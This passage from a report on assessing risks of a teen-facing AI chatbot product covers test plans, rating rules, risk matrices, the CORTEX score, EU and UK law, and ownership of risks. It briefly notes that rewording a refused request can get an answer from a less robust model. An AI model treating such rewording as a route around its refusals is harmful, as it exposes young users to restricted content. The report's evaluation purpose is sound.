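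A pilot could run each of the five configurations that cover every pair 20 times. A sequence that completes in 16% of runs would then have a 97% chance of appearing at least once in its configuration, which is enough to find crude faults before the main test. The main test could spread about 1,230 runs over all 16 configurations, 77 in each. Testing only eight of them, a half-fraction, would save little. Setting up each configuration may be expensive in a factory, but in software most of the cost comes from the runs, and the same number of runs gives the same precision with 16 configurations as with eight.

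### What the plan costs and who could run it

At 1,050 turns each, 1,230 runs come to about 1.3 million turns. If the product's model, the simulated child and the automatic grader together cost one cent a turn, computing would cost about $13,000. Human reviewers should check every run with a completed sequence and an equal number of the other runs. With the invented rates above, they would check roughly 170 runs, which would take 85 hours at half an hour each. Detecting the smaller interaction of 4 points would more than triple the computing cost.

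Building the sealed copy would probably cost much more than running the tests, because engineers have to reproduce the recommender, the notifications and the age predictor without connecting them to real users. The company would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the model, because the same safeguards behaved so differently around two models in the control room.

Outsiders can run only part of this test, because they can't hold an account in one mode or speed up the clock. They also shouldn't test sharing on a live feed. A regulator or an independent laboratory could instead choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, have the company run the test, and check the logs.

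Only the company can check the results on real teenagers. It must not create new gaps for an experiment, but it can randomise the order of its repairs. If it already plans to remove late notifications and clear companions' memories, it could spend a few weeks giving a quarter of teenagers only the first change, a quarter only the second, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. With a million teenagers, of whom 39 in 10,000 are exposed to restricted content in a week, this experiment could detect an interaction of about 7 exposures per 10,000. The delay is defensible only for gaps that the company could tolerate for those weeks. If a gap is severe, everyone should get the repair at once, even though the company loses the comparison.

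## From several findings to one risk rating or release decision

A company may have dozens of findings about a product when it decides whether to release it. An outside assessor has a similar problem when parents ask whether an app is safe. Both need a rule for turning many findings into one judgment, but most of the usual rules discard information about which gaps act together.

### Five rules applied to the same findings

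Suppose assessors of the example product rate each finding from 1 to 5 (minimal, low, moderate, high, unacceptable) and give it a weight:

| Finding | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The age check puts 10% of teenagers in adult mode | 3 | 25% |
| Adult mode fulfils 60% of requests for restricted content | 3 | 25% |
| Teen mode fulfils 2% of such requests | 2 | 20% |
| Teen mode detects 96% of clear crisis disclosures | 1 | 20% |
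| The model gets some homework answers wrong | 1 | 10% |

The two moderate gaps are connected, because a teenager whom the age check misses gets the loose adult mode. A hypothetical second product has the same age check, but its adult mode is as strict as its teen mode, and it keeps voice recordings for too long. The assessors give that fault the same rating and weight as the loose adult mode. The two products therefore have identical sets of ratings, even though the second product's moderate gaps are unrelated.

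Suppose the company tolerates up to 2,000 exposures a week of teenagers to restricted content and requires teen mode to detect 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The exposure figures below come from the earlier calculation for a million teenagers.

| Rule | Example product | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0, low | 2.0, low |
| Weighted sum | 2.2, low | 2.2, low |
| Worst finding | 3, moderate | 3, moderate |
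| Threshold on severe harms | 96%, pass | 96%, pass |
| Estimate for the complete sequence | 3,900 exposures, fail | 1,000 exposures, pass |

Only the last rule distinguishes the two products. Changing the weights would not help, because a weighted sum adds the same amount for a loose adult mode whether or not the age check works. Assessors could add a term for the pair, but only if they already suspect that the pair matters.

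The threshold could reveal a combination of gaps if it applied to all teenagers, including the tenth wrongly placed in adult mode. Suppose adult mode detects only 60% of crisis disclosures. The product would then detect 92.4% across all teenagers and fail. If the test used only correctly classified accounts, the rate would be 96% and the product would pass.

Estimating whole sequences takes the most work and covers only the sequences that someone has listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a compromise that takes less work. Assessors write extra scenarios for how each risk could change or grow as it spreads, and the summary reports the highest level found anywhere. This is the worst-finding rule applied to a list that can include combinations. If the example product's assessors added "a teenager in adult mode gets restricted content" and rated it high, the worst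 finding would rise to high, while the average would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3.

Averages also hide uneven behaviour within a single test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each item came in four altered forms and one realistic scenario. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72 out of 100, where higher is safer. When only the lowest score on each item was counted, Gemma scored 50 and Llama 36.

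Some of that fall is bound to happen when only the worst of five versions counts. A model that passes each version 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. But the two models had the same average, so the gap between them suggests that Llama's failures were spread over more items. If so, someone who rewords a refused request would have a better chance of getting an answer from Llama.

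### How the Youth AI Safety Institute reaches a rating

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the method of its Youth AI Safety Institute. Researchers map the product's features, write a test plan and pose as different kinds of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable. They often repeat a prompt because the answers vary. The company sees the findings before publication and can correct factual errors, but it can't edit or veto the report.

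The Institute judges a product against eight principles: AI should keep children safe, be effective, be fair, put people first, support human connection, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. It also tests for severe harms that it calls Red Lines. These currently cover suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, beliefs that reflect impaired reality, and disordered eating.

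For Red Lines, the Institute sets high minimums because a miss can be fatal, but it doesn't demand perfection. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. A short test can't enforce that limit exactly. In a test with 200 disclosures, a product with a true detection rate of 93% would still pass about one time in six.

Each principle gets one of five risk levels. The Institute weighs the likelihood of a harm against its consequences, using a table that amounts to this:

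| Likelihood | Negligible harm | Limited harm | Considerable harm | Significant harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |
| Infrequent or occasional | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Probable or expected | Low | Moderate | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

A severe harm that occurs at "meaningful frequency" determines the overall rating, however good the rest of the product is. The rating is not an average of the eight principles, because an average would let strengths in some areas, such as excellent privacy settings, offset life-or-death failures in others, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

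This doesn't by itself detect two moderate gaps that interact. If assessors enter age errors and a loose adult mode as separate items, both are rated moderate, and no severe harm raises the rating. The result changes if they enter the complete harm, a teenager receiving restricted content. If they consider the consequence "considerable", the harm might be occasional with only one of the gaps, giving a moderate rating, but probable with both, giving a high one.

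The Institute's method allows for this because it rates documented harms, not features. But testers can document only what they encounter. Where possible, the Institute uses accounts set up as children's, and the age error never occurs in those. To find this combination, testers also need accounts with false adult ages, like those in the Institute's ChatGPT test.

The Institute's attention to scale and exposure also helps. It treats the same failure rate as more serious in a product that millions of children use, and gives more weight to features that a family can't turn off. An assessor following this approach would rate a filter's misses as more serious if every reply went to a public feed. The approach accounts for gaps that increase reach, but it helps less with a protection that weakens over two months, unless someone tests for that long.

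Grok and ChatGPT for Teens were both rated "unacceptable", but each had failures serious enough to justify that rating even if the failures didn't interact. Their ratings therefore don't show how the method would treat moderate gaps.

### What risk matrices get wrong

The Institute's table is a risk matrix, a tool that engineers and managers have used for decades. The risk analyst Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. When severe harms are also rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits Cox with starting an ongoing revolt against matrices.

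An example with invented boundaries for the Institute's table shows how this happens. Suppose "infrequent" means 1 to 10 cases per 1,000 users, "occasional" means 10 to 100, "considerable" harm is 10 to 30 points, and "significant" harm is 30 to 100. A harm of 35 points that affects 2 users in 1,000 is rated high, and its expected total is 70 points per 1,000 users. A harm of 25 points that affects 90 users in 1,000 is rated only moderate, though its expected total is 2,250 points, about 32 times as much.

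An assessor might defend this ranking, because a few deaths can matter more than many minor harms. But the assessor should then make the extra weight on severity explicit. The Institute's general account of its method gives no numerical boundaries for its categories.

Matrices can also understate combined gaps, because dividing a harm into smaller ones can lower its rating. In the example product, teenagers reach restricted content by asking for it, when a companion drifts into it, and from the public feed. Each route might be rated occasional and therefore moderate, while all three together make the harm probable and therefore high. Separate teams will naturally divide the harm this way without meaning to hide it.

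### CORTEX, a composite score

More elaborate scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data, and gave each group a score. Likelihood (L) and impact (I), each from 0 to 5, first go through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

The score then adds five features of the setting, each between 0 and 1. They are the sensitivity of the context (C), the level of governance (G), technical exposure (T), public reach (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). With the default weights:

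CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

For a general-purpose public chatbot, the default settings contribute 0.4375 regardless of the vulnerability. Since U can't exceed 1, the highest possible score is 0.7875. The "critical" band starts at 0.85, so no weakness in such a chatbot can be rated critical, however likely and severe it is.

Muhammad and colleagues say they want the worst combinations of likelihood and impact to escalate disproportionately, but the curve also flattens at the top. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

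CORTEX has no term for interactions. It scores each group separately, and its simulations vary the inputs of one group at a time. "Feedback loop abuse", which includes engagement traps, ties for the lowest score of the 29 groups. Its likelihood is zero because CORTEX ranks groups by their number of reported incidents, and this one had three. Muhammad and colleagues warn that it could "accelerate other risks", but the score doesn't include this effect. They acknowledge that incident databases miss many cases and that their impact scores rely heavily on expert judgment.

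### What the law requires

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closer to requiring a combined assessment. Very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service "and its related systems". They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

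According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the Act lists five factors whose influence companies must consider: recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions and their enforcement, the selection and presentation of adverts, and data practices. The list doesn't mention age checks or streaks, but the words "in particular" mean it isn't exhaustive. Companies must consider whether and how each factor influences a risk, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to consider how the factors affect one another. A company could therefore assess all five separately and never examine what happens when moderation misses something that the recommender then promotes.

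Chatbots now fall partly under this regime, since the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company's first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, when the designation takes effect.

Existing risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA) are a poor model. Liberties and EPD's *DSA Risk Assessment* found that the second round lacked baseline measures, amplification rates and comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. Recommender systems were the hardest part to assess from outside. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the reports and audits legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. They have built a library of them that AI assistants can search.

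The European Commission has begun to act on the quality of risk assessments. On 3 December 2026 it made a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe scam adverts were on Facebook and Instagram. It said the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, and that Meta had not sufficiently examined tactics such as fake endorsements by public figures. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

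The online marketplace Temu has already received a €200 million fine. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's action plan in October. Temu must use "reliable metrics" to analyse the risks of its own platform, including the limits of its moderation, the possible spread of illegal goods by its recommenders, and sellers' manipulation of its features. All three affect the same harm, so Temu could assess them together by following a listing from one to the next. Neither the Meta finding nor Temu's plan, as published, depends on an interaction between features.

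Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more specific about how features contribute to harm. Companies assessing illegal content must consider their algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread. If children are likely to use the service, companies must also consider features that affect how much children use it, such as autoplay, and how that use affects the risk. They must reassess before making any significant change to the service's design or operation.

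Ofcom publishes profiles of the risk factors for different kinds of service, which companies have to take into account. Under its guidance, companies assign a separate risk level to each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content. Assessing one harm at a time suits combined gaps better than assessing one feature at a time, because every feature that contributes to the harm belongs in the same assessment. The assessor still has to work out their joint effect.

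### Frontier developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most powerful models publish safety frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. These frameworks offer little help with combinations of product features. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The frameworks focused on predefined catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most included almost nothing about how the company would find unknown risks.

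These documents don't address events like a teenager getting past an age check and sharing a companion's story. Even for catastrophic risks, they usually call for a separate decision on each risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that rules for accepting the total risk are often absent or implicit. They consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

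Older industries have ways to decide whether total risk is acceptable. One lets a company accept a new risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. That trade is dangerous when the risks interact. In the example product, stricter voice settings would not protect the teenagers whom the age check misses from a looser adult mode, even if the two changes appeared to offset each other.

### Whether a combined rating is too easy to steer

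Anyone who combines findings has to choose a scale, weights, a limit and a list of harmful sequences, and a company can make those choices to get the result it wants. Adding three findings rated minimal to the example product's list would lower the average from 2.0 to 1.6, so a company could improve its score by testing more things that work. It could also split a serious harm into findings small enough that each looked moderate.

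Outside assessment doesn't automatically prevent this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, in many early "external" AI audits the developer could choose and pay the assessor, define the scope and sometimes veto negative results. The Institute says it uses judgment and that its ratings are "not the mechanical output of a formula", so two careful assessors could reach different ratings from the same evidence.

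But approving each part separately is also a judgment, because it assumes that the parts don't interact. In the example product, the interaction between age errors and the loose adult mode causes 2,900 exposures a week. A company that approves the two parts separately accepts those exposures without recording them, and nobody can challenge the assumption because it isn't in any report. This is a good reason to make a combined judgment and to restrict how the company makes it.

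The most useful restriction is to fix the limit and the sequences before seeing the results. The assessor should also publish the findings behind the rating and say what would reverse it. The example product exceeds its limit of 2,000 exposures unless the age error is below about 3.4% or teenagers ask for restricted content about half as often as assumed, so a critic can dispute those two numbers.

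Readers need this detail because it is easy to read too much into a single score. Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard lets users switch between average and worst-case scores. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Who owns a risk that crosses teams

A combined rating achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. The age team and the content team each have a moderate gap, and each can reasonably say the other's gap is the problem. The IBM developers who reported limited ownership of risks from other teams' components were in a similar position.

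Senior management doesn't reliably fill the gap. In Stelling and colleagues' review, the median framework scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. These scores are based on published commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. Liberties and EPD found that platforms described their governance too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether the relevant teams had enough resources. CORTEX counts unassigned ownership as a weakness, but raising R from a chatbot's default of 0.60 to 0.80, the top of the range for that weakness, adds only 0.03 to the score.

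The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operating teams, with a head who reports directly to the management body. This function can check an assessment and report problems, but it doesn't run the age check or the filter. A company also needs one person responsible for each serious harm, with the power to delay a release by any team that contributes to it. For the example product, that person would be responsible for "teenagers receive restricted content" and would repeat the estimate whenever a team changed something on the path to that harm.

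The owner can turn the limit into a budget that the teams share. To stay within 2,000 exposures, the age team could cut its errors from 10% to 3.4%, or the content team could cut the share of teenagers' requests that adult mode fulfils from 60% to 22%. Alternatively, both teams could make smaller cuts, to about 6% and 35%. Each team would still be responsible for its own number, even with an owner. If the teams couldn't meet the limit by the launch date, the owner could restrict adult mode to users who had proved their age with a document, and release the rest of the product on time.
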